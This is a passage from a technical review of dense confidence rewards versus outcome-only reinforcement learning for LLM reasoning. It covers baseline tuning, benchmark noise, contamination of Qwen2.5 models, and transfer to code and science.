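The results of SPAE's sweep are harder to tell apart from noise. Its two weights control the reward for changes in potential and the saturation penalty.

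| Weight on changes in potential | Weight on saturation penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 63.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 62.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 62.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 63.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 62.68 |

On the same model, REINFORCE++ scored 62.41% and DAPO scored 62.73%. The worst of the five SPAE settings ties with REINFORCE++, and two of the five score below DAPO. The five settings average 63.03%, which is 0.6 points above REINFORCE++ and 0.3 above DAPO, while the chosen setting is 1.45 points above REINFORCE++ and 1.13 above DAPO.

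The standard deviation of the five scores is 0.56 points. Even if the weights had no effect, random errors of that size would put the best of five about 0.66 points above the average, and the actual gap is 0.83 points. The ablation of the saturation penalty also suggests errors about this large. Accuracy was 63.98% with no penalty, 63.27% with a weight of 0.1 and 63.86% with a weight of 0.5. The dip at 0.1 is more likely to be chance than a real effect of a slight penalty.

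The same weights on the other two models give a fairer estimate of SPAE's lead, because Wu and colleagues report no sweep on those models. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SPAE beat REINFORCE++ by 0.8 points and DAPO by 0.1. On Qwen3-4B, it beat them by 1.4 and 0.8 points. Without selection, SPAE keeps its lead over REINFORCE++, but its lead over DAPO shrinks to an average of about 0.4 points.

### Published and reproduced Dr. GRPO scores

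PACR's baseline can be compared with two outside measurements. Liu and colleagues published scores for their own Dr. GRPO models, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) later retested those models with repeated sampling. The table gives unweighted averages over the five benchmarks in the PACR study.

| Model | Dr. GRPO, published | Dr. GRPO, reproduced for PACR | Dr. GRPO, retested | Dense-PACR |
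|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.1 | 41.7 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 49.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 |

Measured against the published scores, PACR's gain falls from 2.5 to 2.1 points on the smaller model and from 3.0 to 1.2 on the larger. On the larger model, the gain on AIME 2024 disappears because the published Dr. GRPO model and Dense-PACR both scored 43.3%.

The published models aren't clearly stronger, though. The reproduced ones did worse on AIME and AMC but better on the three largest tests, and they lead by about 2.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.6 at 7 billion if every problem counts equally. In the retest, the larger published model averaged 28.0% on AIME over ten runs, close to the reproduced model's 30.0% and far below the published 43.3%. PACR's baseline therefore seems sound. The published AIME score came from greedy decoding. Dense-PACR's identical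 score did too, and might fall in the same way under repeated sampling.

The GRPO-VPS baseline looks weaker. On the four benchmarks in that study, the Dr. GRPO models that Wang and colleagues trained averaged 41.4% at 1.5 billion parameters and 51.0% at 7 billion, while GRPO-VPS averaged 43.6% and 52.3%. The retested Dr. GRPO models, which another group trained with outcome-only rewards, averaged 44.8% and 54.4%, higher than GRPO-VPS at both sizes.

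Some of that difference comes from the evaluations. Hochlehnert and colleagues tuned the sampling settings for each model, allowed somewhat longer answers and used MATH500 instead of the full MATH test. Both groups also tested Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, which averaged 51.2% in the retest and 50.1% in the GRPO-VPS study. Subtracting this 1.1-point gap from the retested Dr. GRPO scores gives about 43.7% and 53.3%, level with GRPO-VPS at the smaller model size and a point ahead at the larger. Calibrating with only one model is crude, but the result suggests that Wang and colleagues' Dr. GRPO baseline was about two points below what the algorithm can achieve.

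The untrained model is an even weaker baseline. Wang and colleagues report total gains of 27.7 and 31.0 points over the untrained Qwen models, the smaller of which scored 22.6% on MATH. Liu and colleagues measured the same model at 33.0% on MATH500 with Qwen's prompt template (fixed text placed around the question) and 61.8% with no template. Much of the gain over the untrained model may be ability that the template had suppressed. Outcome-only training also recovers this ability, so the total gains are weak evidence of the dense reward's effect.

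### Audits of outcome-only training

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested nine public models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a starting model in the MRT and SHAPE experiments. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests for their three models, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. On AIME 2024, the three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the starting model.

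Outcome-only training therefore often improves this starting model only a little, but it can improve it by more than the 1.1 points that GRPO added in the MRT experiments. DeepScaleR, which had a much longer round of outcome-only training, averaged 53.0% over six benchmarks in the retest, 4.6 points above the starting model's 48.4%. The two gains are only roughly comparable because the tests and training budgets differ.

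Results are better for Qwen2.5-Math, the model family used in the PACR and GRPO-VPS experiments. In the retest, Dr. GRPO still raised MATH500 accuracy from 51.7% to 73.5% on the smaller model and from 64.3% to 79.4% on the larger one.

Testing finished models can't reveal how much better tuning would have helped. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, addressed this by changing one component of outcome-only training at a time. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without earlier instruction training, on easy, medium and hard problems. The best choice often depended on the model or the data:

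- Raising the upper clipping limit helped the instruction-trained models. The 4-billion-parameter one did best at 0.32, the highest value tried, and the 8-billion one at 0.28. On models without instruction training, a higher limit made little difference or reduced accuracy.
- Averaging the loss over all tokens, as DAPO does, helped models without instruction training. Averaging within each response first, as GRPO does, usually worked better for the others.
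- Leaving out the division by the standard deviation made training more stable on easy problems, where most rewards in a group are the same. It hardly mattered on hard ones.

A simple combination of REINFORCE++'s normalization and DAPO's loss averaging beat both GRPO and DAPO on average over six mathematics benchmarks.

These results make it risky to use one recipe for several models. Wu and colleagues set the upper clipping limit to 0.28 for every model, including Qwen3-4B, on which DAPO scored slightly below the untrained model. A limit of 0.32 might have improved both the DAPO baseline and SPAE, so its effect on the gap between them is unknown. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning added only about two points to instruction-trained models, which leaves little room for either method to improve scores.

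### A speed-up from normalization alone

Dense rewards are supposed to speed up learning by giving different parts of a trace different credit. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, show that outcome-only GRPO already does this to some extent. Several answers to one question often begin with the same words. The update for those words adds up the advantages of all the answers that share them, so it depends on the average reward of those answers. (The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens.)

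In their example, six answers have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.42. The third, fourth and fifth answers share an opening and average 0.33. GRPO therefore makes this opening less likely, even though it led to the best answer, and applies the penalty once for each of the three answers. The modified λ-GRPO divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share the text up to that point, so the penalty counts only once. The extra calculation took about ten seconds per training run.

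Sullivan and Koller compared λ-GRPO with GRPO on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained each model with and without a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. In all four comparisons, λ-GRPO reached a higher peak validation accuracy, and it did so in fewer than half as many steps on average, without using forced answers or confidence measurements.

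The exact size of the speed-up is uncertain. The validation set had only 125 problems, so the step at which accuracy peaks depends partly on chance, and Sullivan and Koller mention no repeated runs outside a toy task. Still, the dense methods' learning curves are not compared with a baseline that includes this change, so it is unclear how much of their early advantage would remain.

The benchmark results also show that one ordinary setting can strongly affect a baseline. The table gives the Qwen model's average accuracy over five benchmarks, which was 51.8% before training.

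| Weight of the KL penalty | GRPO | λ-GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | 55.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.04 | 53.9 | 57.4 | 3.5 |

Increasing the KL weight from zero raised plain GRPO's score by 5.6 points, more than any dense method's average gain over outcome-only training on mathematics benchmarks. It also halved λ-GRPO's apparent gain over plain GRPO, which was 7.4 points at a weight of zero, where plain GRPO training had made the model worse. Small test sets explain only part of the shift, because plain GRPO's accuracy also rose from 76.6% to 86.6% on the 500 problems of MATH500. The effect was much smaller on Llama, where GRPO's average rose by 1.5 points and λ-GRPO's gain fell from 1.6 points to −0.2.

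The PACR and SPAE experiments use no KL penalty for any method, and neither study reports trying one. Their outcome-only baselines improved on most of the starting models, so the damage in the λ-GRPO experiment may not have occurred in these studies. Nobody has measured how much adding a KL penalty would have helped the baselines.

### What shared code controls for

Yoon, Wang and Wu and their colleagues avoided a more serious problem by training their main outcome-only baselines themselves, with the same code and data as their dense methods. Scores from different laboratories can differ for trivial reasons. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, AIME 2024 accuracy varied by up to 8 points. Changing the evaluation software lowered one model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. Comparing a dense method with scores copied from another paper could therefore shift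 the measured difference by several points in either direction.

Using the same settings for both methods may favour the outcome-only baseline. PACR uses the training software that Liu and colleagues used for Dr. GRPO, and SPAE takes its clipping limits from DAPO. If the developers of these outcome-only methods tuned the defaults, they did so without a dense reward. A dense method that outperforms the baseline under these settings might improve further with settings tuned for it.

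Shared code, however, doesn't guarantee an equal number of tuning attempts or the right control. SPAE combines DAPO's sampling with REINFORCE++'s normalization, but Wu and colleagues only report scores for those two methods separately, not for the combination without SPAE's additions. The closest version keeps the saturation penalty but drops the reward for changes in potential, and it scored 62.47%. The missing control would probably score about the same, since the penalty barely affects accuracy.

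A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of trials. If researchers try eight weights for the dense reward, they could also try eight combinations of learning rate, clipping limit and KL weight for the baseline. They would choose the best setting for each method on problems outside the test sets, then retrain with new random seeds before testing, because a setting that won through a lucky run is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. The search would take sixteen runs and the final comparison a few more, with each run fitting on one machine for models of the size in the PACR experiments.

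## Noise in small test sets and contaminated benchmarks

Even if two training methods are equally good, chance can separate their scores by several points. The test may happen to contain problems that suit one of the models, or one model may have been luckier with its sampled answers. One training run may also have gone better by chance, since the random seed affects which traces the model learns from. Averaging over many sampled answers reduces only the luck in sampling.

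### Problems and answers

If a model answers each of n problems once and its expected accuracy is p, the standard error of its measured accuracy (the typical size of the chance error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 30% accuracy on the 30 problems of one AIME exam, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points. At 80% accuracy on the 500 problems of MATH500, it is 1.8 percentage points.

This error combines luck in the problems with luck in the answers. If the model gives k answers to each problem, then

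variance of the score = (V + W/k) / n,

where V is the variance of the success rate from one problem to another, and W is the average variance of a single answer to a given problem. Only W shrinks with more answers.

Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated the same models repeatedly to measure how much chance in the answers affects scores. Across 20 evaluations of each of nine models, a single model's score varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. In their retest of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the nine models trained from it, the average score on AIME 2024 was 31%, with a typical standard deviation between evaluations of 5.4 points. At that accuracy, the formula for one answer per problem gives a total standard error of 8.4 points. Subtracting the variance between evaluations leaves a standard error of about 6.5 points from the choice of problems.

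| Answers per problem | Error from answers | Error from problems | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 16 barely reduces the error. Two AIME exams with one answer per problem would give a total error of 6.0 points, lower than one exam with any number of answers.

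Ai and colleagues describe their roughly 1,000 answers per benchmark as enough for a low-variance estimate. For AIME, those are 960 answers to only 30 problems, so the standard error at 35% accuracy is more than four times the 1.5 points it would be with 960 different problems.

### Comparing two models on the same problems

These errors apply to a single model's score. A comparison between two models is more precise if both answer the same problems, because a hard set of problems lowers both scores. The choice of problems then affects the comparison only to the extent that one model's advantage varies from problem to problem.

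Suppose two models each give 16 answers per problem on AIME. If they took different exams of the same kind, the standard error of the difference would be 6.6 × √2 ≈ 9.3 points. If they take the same exam and the advantage of one over the other has a standard deviation of 15 points across problems, the choice of problems contributes 15/√30 ≈ 2.7 points and the answers contribute 1.9. The total is 3.3 points. (The 15 points are an assumption, since the published averages don't reveal this spread.)

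When two models each give one greedy answer per problem, only the problems that exactly one of them solves help show which is better. If the models are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that solves each of these problems. In the PACR experiments, Yoon and colleagues report a gain of four AIME problems on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The strongest case for PACR would be that it solved everything the baseline solved and four more. Even then, a split of four to none in one direction or the other would occur by chance one time in eight. The split would have to be at least six to none for that probability to fall below the usual threshold of one in twenty, and six problems are 20 points on AIME. If the AIME scores are averages over three training runs, they give somewhat more information than this.

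By the same test, the two extra problems that Gai and colleagues report on each of AIME 2025 and HMMT are even weaker evidence of a real difference, because a split of two to none happens by chance half the time.

### What each protocol can resolve

| Method | Decoding | Answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| PACR | Greedy | One from each of three training runs |
| GRPO-VPS | Temperature 1 | 4 |
| SPAE | Temperature 0.6 | 16 |
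| SHAPE | Temperature 0.6 | 32 on AIME and AMC, 4 on Minerva Math, 2 on MATH500 |
| Progressive shaping | Sampled | At least 64 on AIME and HMMT, at least 512 on filtered problems |

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluations on small tests. GRPO-VPS uses fewer than ten, while SPAE and SHAPE use more than ten on AIME and AMC.

Their measurements also allow an estimate of how large a gap random variation in the answers could produce. The next table uses the standard deviation they found on AIME 2024 for the same model or a closely related one. The margin is two standard errors of the difference, which chance alone would exceed about one time in twenty.

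| Comparison | Difference on AIME 2024 | Margin for luck in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO-VPS and GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | −3.3 | 4.5 |
| GRPO-VPS and GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +1.7 | 4.4 |
| SPAE and DAPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +3.1 | 4.5 |
| SHAPE and GRPO, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +2.4 | 2.4 |
| SHAPE and GRPO, DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.0 | 3.3 |

Only SHAPE's gain on DeepScaleR is clearly outside its margin. The margins are approximate, because a standard deviation estimated from ten evaluations can easily be off by a quarter, and the studies use different sampling settings. The margins also exclude variation from the choice of problems and from the training run, so the full uncertainty is larger.

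The larger tests can detect smaller differences. The full MATH test has 5,000 problems, so one answer per problem gives a standard error of about 0.65 points at 70% accuracy, and Wang and colleagues reduced it further by averaging four evaluations. GRPO-VPS's gain of 3.4 points over GRPO on the smaller Qwen model is far too large to be test noise. Its gain of 1.7 points over Dr. GRPO probably is too, but the gain of 0.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter model could be chance. Progressive shaping's gain of 2.9 points on 500 held-out problems also looks too large to be test noise. With 512 answers per problem, random variation in the answers adds almost no error, and if the method's advantage had a standard deviation of 20 points across problems, the standard error would be 0.9 points.

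Much of the noise in benchmark averages comes from AIME. If chance variation in the answers accounts for the same share of the variance on the other tests, SPAE's average over six benchmarks has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, mostly from the two AIME exams. The largest lead over DAPO that Wu and colleagues report, 1.1 points, only just reaches that margin. SHAPE's average over five benchmarks has a similar margin of about one point, well below its gains of 2.6 to 3.8 points.

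### Variation between training runs

Even with a precise evaluation, another pair of training runs could give a different result. The most useful measurement of this variation comes from 24 paired runs by Singh and colleagues. The interval for one dense method's difference from outcome-only GRPO ran from −1.2 to +0.3 points, which implies that the difference had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points across pairs. A single pair would then have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, larger than most gains reported for dense confidence rewards on mathematics. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 15 pairs.

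Each dense method was tested on three models, which provides some repetition. The table shows the average gain over the three models, with a margin calculated from the borrowed figure of 1.8 points. PACR has a smaller margin because Yoon and colleagues trained each model three times. The papers on GRPO-VPS, SPAE and SHAPE mention no repeated runs.

| Method and baseline | Average gain over three models | Margin for luck in training |
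|---|---|---|
| SHAPE and GRPO | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| PACR and Dr. GRPO | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GRPO-VPS and GRPO | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| SPAE and DAPO | 0.7 | 2.0 |

By this estimate, SHAPE and PACR improve on their baselines by more than chance in training would explain, and the results for GRPO-VPS and SPAE are inconclusive. Without AIME, PACR's average gain falls to 1.0 point, which is within the margin. The margins don't account for how well the baselines were tuned. The figure of 1.8 points comes from short solutions by one small model, so it could be too low or too high for longer training on other models.

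SHAPE had higher accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but the size of its gains is better evidence than the number of wins. The wins are weaker evidence than they appear because a lucky training run raises a model's scores on all five benchmarks together. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, SHAPE would win all 15 by chance once in 32,768 tries. In the extreme case where a model's five scores always move together, there are only three independent comparisons, and SHAPE would win all of them by chance one time in eight.

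### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated if its problems, perhaps with their solutions, were in a model's training data. Websites publish AIME problems and solutions soon after each exam, and MATH has been public since 2021. A model trained on a large copy of the web may therefore reproduce a memorized answer while appearing to work it out. Two studies from 2025 suggest that this is a serious problem for Qwen2.5, the model family that PACR and GRPO-VPS mainly used.

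In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several rewards, some of which had little or nothing to do with correctness.

| What earned a reward | Points gained on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: rewards assigned at random | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

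Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. The model can't have learned any mathematics from them, so training must have brought out something it could already do. Shao and colleagues identify one such skill, reasoning by writing program code without running it. The share of answers using it rose from 65% to over 90%, even under uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which on balance favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. The rewards that worked for Qwen often failed for Llama and OLMo models.

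*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tests whether Qwen2.5 has memorized the benchmarks. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered only 2.0% correctly.

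The same study generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the reinforcement learning on them. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5's accuracy, but random and wrong rewards didn't. This result supports memorization as an explanation for the strange gains on MATH500, but it doesn't rule out the explanation based on code, since a habit that helps on competition problems may not help with long calculations.

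### Consequences for comparisons on Qwen models

Contamination is another reason to distrust gains over an untrained Qwen2.5 model. If random rewards can add 21 points on MATH500, a total gain of 30 points is a poor measure of how much reasoning the model has learned.

Contamination affects the comparison between a dense method and outcome-only training much less than the scores themselves, because both models start from the same base model and are tested on the same problems. Recalling answers raises both scores but doesn't necessarily create a difference between them, and it can even hide a real one. If both models recall the answers to half the problems, a real improvement of four points on the other half appears as only two points on the full test.

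Contamination could still favour a dense method if its reward makes recall easier. PACR and GRPO-VPS reward text that makes the known answer more probable, and a phrase that triggers a memorized solution can do this just as effectively as a valid deduction. Contamination could also put these methods at a disadvantage, because a model that recalls the answer at once has high confidence before the reasoning begins, which leaves little increase to reward.

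Dense rewards also update the model on groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. The random-reward result suggests that these extra updates might help Qwen2.5-Math even if they carried no information about the reasoning. A simple control would shuffle the confidence gains among the segments of each trace before training, so that the rewards kept the same size and frequency but no longer identified the useful segments. If the shuffled version did as well as the original, the measurement of confidence would not explain the gain. The effect of the extra updates is probably far smaller than 21 points, because the outcome-only baseline already includes much of the easy improvement that random rewards can produce, but the gains from dense rewards are also small.

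Testing on newer exams is a partial check for contamination. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the published Dr. GRPO models on AIME 2024, which took place before Qwen2.5-Math was released, and on AIME 2025, which took place after.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after training | AIME 2025, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 → 16.0 | 5.7 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 |

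Outcome-only training added 7.3 points to the larger model's score on AIME 2024 and almost nothing to its score on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this pattern as overfitting. The same pattern would appear if the model recalled the 2024 problems, and it might also appear because the 2025 exam is harder. In any of these cases, AIME 2024 alone is a poor guide to progress on these models, and it is the only AIME exam in the PACR and GRPO-VPS results.

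On the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, SHAPE beat GRPO by 2.4 and 7.0 points on AIME 2024 and by 4.3 and 4.8 points on AIME 2025. The average gain is almost the same on both exams, so memorized 2024 problems are unlikely to explain it. SPAE's lead over DAPO on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B falls from 3.1 points on AIME 2024 to 1.3 on AIME 2025, but that drop is well within the noise. Gai and colleagues' Countdown puzzles also avoid contamination because they are computer-generated.

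### Llama and Gemma

PACR, SHAPE and progressive shaping have been tested only on Qwen models or models built from them. SPAE and GRPO-VPS have each been tested on one model from another family. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, SPAE and DAPO differed by less than half a point on every benchmark. On Gemma-2-2B, GRPO-VPS led GRPO by 0.6 points on average. Excluding small exams, its largest gain on that model was 0.6 points on MATH, close to the smallest difference that test can detect.

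These results don't clearly show higher accuracy outside the Qwen family, but they also don't show that the gains are specific to Qwen. Chance variation in the answers alone could explain why SPAE's lead over DAPO was a point larger on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B than on Llama. Gemma scored so low that it may not have been strong enough to benefit. The reduction in trace length is more robust, since both methods shortened traces at least as much on these models as on the Qwen ones.

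## Results on code and other subjects beyond mathematics

Most comparisons of dense confidence rewards use problems whose answer is a number or a short expression, which a trainer can score with little compute after cutting the reasoning trace at any point. Multiple-choice answers are just as easy to score, and a few studies report results on science, general knowledge and images. Code is harder to score this way because the answer is a whole program.

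### Why programs are hard to score

Suppose a task is to detect duplicates in a list, and the reference solution sorts the list and compares neighbours. A model might plan to store the items in a set instead, which works equally well. As its reasoning develops this plan, the sorting program becomes less likely. PACR and GRPO-VPS, which score steps by the probability of the known answer, could therefore penalize steps that lead to a correct program.

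Sampling forced answers and testing them would avoid this problem, as it does for Countdown puzzles, but it would take far more computation. With eight segments, SHAPE's 64 forced answers per trace add at most 1,024 tokens. If each were a 300-token program, they would add 19,200 tokens, nearly five times the length of a 4,000-token trace, and the trainer would have to run all 64 programs. A forced program may also be weak evidence about the trace, because a model can work out much of the solution while writing the code.

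Ai and colleagues list code generation among the areas where measuring progress poses "distinct challenges", and they trained SHAPE only on mathematics.

### What happens with long reference answers

Long answers cause problems even without competing solutions, because the model is very unlikely to reproduce one exactly. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested several rewards based on the probability of a reference answer. These rewards are not dense, because the trainer scores the reference answer only once, after the model has written a complete trace, and all the tokens in the trace share the result.

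The table shows the results of training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematical proofs. A log-probability closer to zero means the model assigns the reference proof a higher probability. Trace lengths include a few formatting tokens.

| Training | Average log-probability per token | Trace length |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.287 | 474 |
| Reward: probability of the whole proof | −1.286 | 470 |
| Reward: average probability of its tokens | −1.116 | 9 |
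| Reward: log-probability of the whole proof | −1.112 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no trace | −1.113 | 5 |

The model learned almost nothing when the reward was the plain probability. At the starting average of −1.287 per token, a 200-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹². Raising the average to −1.112 would multiply that probability by more than 10¹⁵, but the reward would still be practically zero. The log-probability would rise by 35, a change the model can easily learn from.

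However, the model that learned from log-probabilities shortened its reasoning traces to almost nothing, and it predicted the proofs no better than a model fine-tuned to write them directly. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that shorter traces tended to have higher log-probabilities before training, which would push the model towards brevity. Penalizing short traces preserved the reasoning but made the predictions worse. They also note that their update contains a second term, which trains the model directly on the reference answer, much as supervised fine-tuning does.

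These results suggest that if the dense methods scored a reference program on code, GRPO-VPS would reduce to outcome-only training, because the differences in plain probability it uses would be close to zero throughout. PACR's log gains and SPAE's average token probability would still provide a signal, but both would measure resemblance to that one program. A program with a single wrong operator can have almost the same average token probability as a correct one. The traces might not collapse as they did for proofs, because the dense methods keep an outcome reward, which for code could come from running tests.

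The same study also tested two sets of mathematics problems with short answers. When the models always chose the most probable token, training on log-probability gave about the same accuracy as outcome-only training, or better. When the models sampled at temperature 1, those trained on log-probability scored 7 to 13 points lower than those trained only on outcomes. PACR also uses log-probabilities, and its published scores all come from choosing the most probable token. Its outcome reward may prevent a similar loss, but confirming this would require an evaluation with sampling.

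### Mathematics-trained models tested on code

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained a model on code with a dense confidence reward and compared it with outcome-only training. The closest evidence comes from Ai and colleagues, who tested their mathematics-trained models on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competitive programming problems. They also tested the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

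| Starting model | Code: GRPO | Code: MRT | Code: SHAPE | Science: GRPO | Science: MRT | Science: SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 19.1 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 36.6 | 35.9 | 38.4 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 23.4 | 25.2 | 25.8 | 40.6 | 41.9 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4 | 54.1 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 52.5 | 54.4 |

SHAPE beat GRPO by 2.3 to 3.2 points on code, slightly less than on mathematics. Its gains on science were 1.1 to 1.8 points, or two to four questions. The code and science scores come from the same training runs as the mathematics scores, so a run that went well by luck would raise all three.

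Ai and colleagues describe the code results as positive transfer from mathematics. That would require the models to write better code after training than before, but the paper includes no scores from before training. GRPO may instead have made the models worse at code, and SHAPE may have harmed them less. If the models trained with SHAPE also produced fewer runaway answers than those trained with GRPO on LiveCodeBench, as they did on mathematics, they would score higher without having learned anything specific to programming. MRT's results fit this kind of explanation, because MRT beat GRPO on code only with DeepScaleR, the one model where it also beat GRPO on mathematics.

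### Other dense rewards on code

An earlier comparison did train on code, but with a learned reward. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which produced the Eurus model that appears in the GRPO-VPS comparison. PRIME trains a second language model to predict whether complete answers succeed, and keeps updating it as the main model learns. The reward for a token is

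r_t = β × ln(p_reward(token t) / p_reference(token t)),

where p_reward is the probability that the second model gives to the token, p_reference is the probability from a fixed copy of the starting model, and β sets the scale. The formula needs no forced answers and never scores the correct answer.

The baseline was RLOO, an outcome-only method that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. For code, the outcome reward was the share of tests passed, so the baseline already gave partial credit. After 240 steps of training on mathematics and code, PRIME scored 31.1% on LeetCode problems and RLOO scored 28.3%. On LiveCodeBench, PRIME scored 27.5% and RLOO 26.7%. The LeetCode scores are consistent with a test of 180 problems, in which case the gain would be five problems. PRIME's LeetCode score rose to 36.1% at step 320 and fell to 33.3% by step 592, so a 2.8-point lead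 at one checkpoint is weak evidence. The reported average over all seven benchmarks also overstates the gain. Cui and colleagues list 36.9% for RLOO, but its seven scores average 38.1%, which reduces PRIME's lead from 4.1 points to 2.9.

Later work on partial credit suggests that a denser reward doesn't necessarily help on code. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) found that rewarding the share of tests passed did no better than rewarding only programs that pass every test. The pass-rate reward was denser, since 47.2% of programs in groups with differing rewards received a value between 0 and 1. The study attributes the failure to the direction of the updates. For example, a slow program can pass every small test, but improving it may not bring the model closer to the faster algorithm that the remaining tests require. *Beyond Binary* (2026) identifies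 a related bias, in which redundant easy tests outweigh the few hard ones. A dense reward that measured confidence by the share of tests passed would have both problems wherever the trace is cut. If it instead counted only programs that pass every test, it would often be zero until late in the trace.

Other methods reward the model for certainty in its own output, whether or not the program is correct. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), GRPO with correctness rewards solved 17.9% of LiveCodeBench problems after 80 steps, compared with 14.7% for the better of the two leading certainty rewards. In a related experiment, accuracy with another certainty reward had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. These results are evidence against replacing correctness tests with certainty rewards, but none of the dense methods do that.

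Coding agents offer a more promising way to measure progress because they often have code to run before they finish. *WebCoder* (2026) trains an agent that builds web applications. Whenever the agent fetches a page from its own running application, the trainer records how well the page's text meets each requirement on a list. These records serve as potentials, which move credit between segments but leave the attempt's total unchanged, much as exact shaping would. The method needs neither forced programs nor a reference solution, but it can't score a plan before the agent has code to run.

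*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses execution to score intermediate steps. It inserts print statements into a program and rewards the model for predicting what each one will output. Running the program gives the exact outputs, so the reward doesn't depend on the probability the model assigns to a reference program.

### Science and general knowledge

Wang and colleagues' work on GRPO-VPS is the most direct test of a dense confidence reward outside mathematics. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on WebInstruct, a collection of questions from subjects including physics, business and economics. They evaluated it on TheoremQA, which tests the application of theorems, and MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test covering 14 subject groups.

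| Benchmark | GRPO-VPS | Gain over GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 37.8 | 1.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 54.4 | 1.7 |
| TheoremQA | 37.3 | 2.4 |
| WebInstruct, held-out questions | 73.9 | 3.6 |

The gain is largest on questions from the same source as the training data. The MMLU-Pro result is the most precise because that test has about 12,000 questions, so the 1.7-point gain is too large to be explained by which questions were chosen. Chance variation between training runs could still explain it, since Wang and colleagues mention no repeated runs. Answers on MMLU-Pro were 5% shorter than GRPO's, a much smaller reduction than on mathematics.

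GRPO-VPS scored higher than GRPO in all 14 subject groups of MMLU-Pro. The largest gains were in chemistry (4.4 points) and engineering (3.4), where many questions involve calculation, but philosophy gained 3.1 and physics only 0.2. In law, history and health, GRPO scored lower than the untrained model, and GRPO-VPS recovered only part of the loss. In law, accuracy was 24.8% before training, 22.1% with GRPO and 23.9% with GRPO-VPS. The dense reward seems to have reduced the loss of accuracy in these subjects without teaching the model anything new about them.

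*P2S*, by Zhong, Liu and colleagues, tested a related reward on questions with short free-form answers. The trainer shows the model the correct answer, has it write several chains of reasoning, and keeps the one that makes the answer most likely as a reference. It then scores each step of an ordinary trace by how much the trace so far raises the log-probability of the rest of the reference chain. It scores the last step by the log-probability of the correct answer. The trainer uses a weighted average of these scores as one reward for the whole trace, rather than rewarding each step separately.

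The baseline was supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, with a reward for sharing words with the correct answer. Three language models judged the answers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from the baseline's 68.4% to 70.7% on DROP, a reading comprehension test, and from 22.4% to 24.3% on medical questions. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on DROP rose by 2.9 points.

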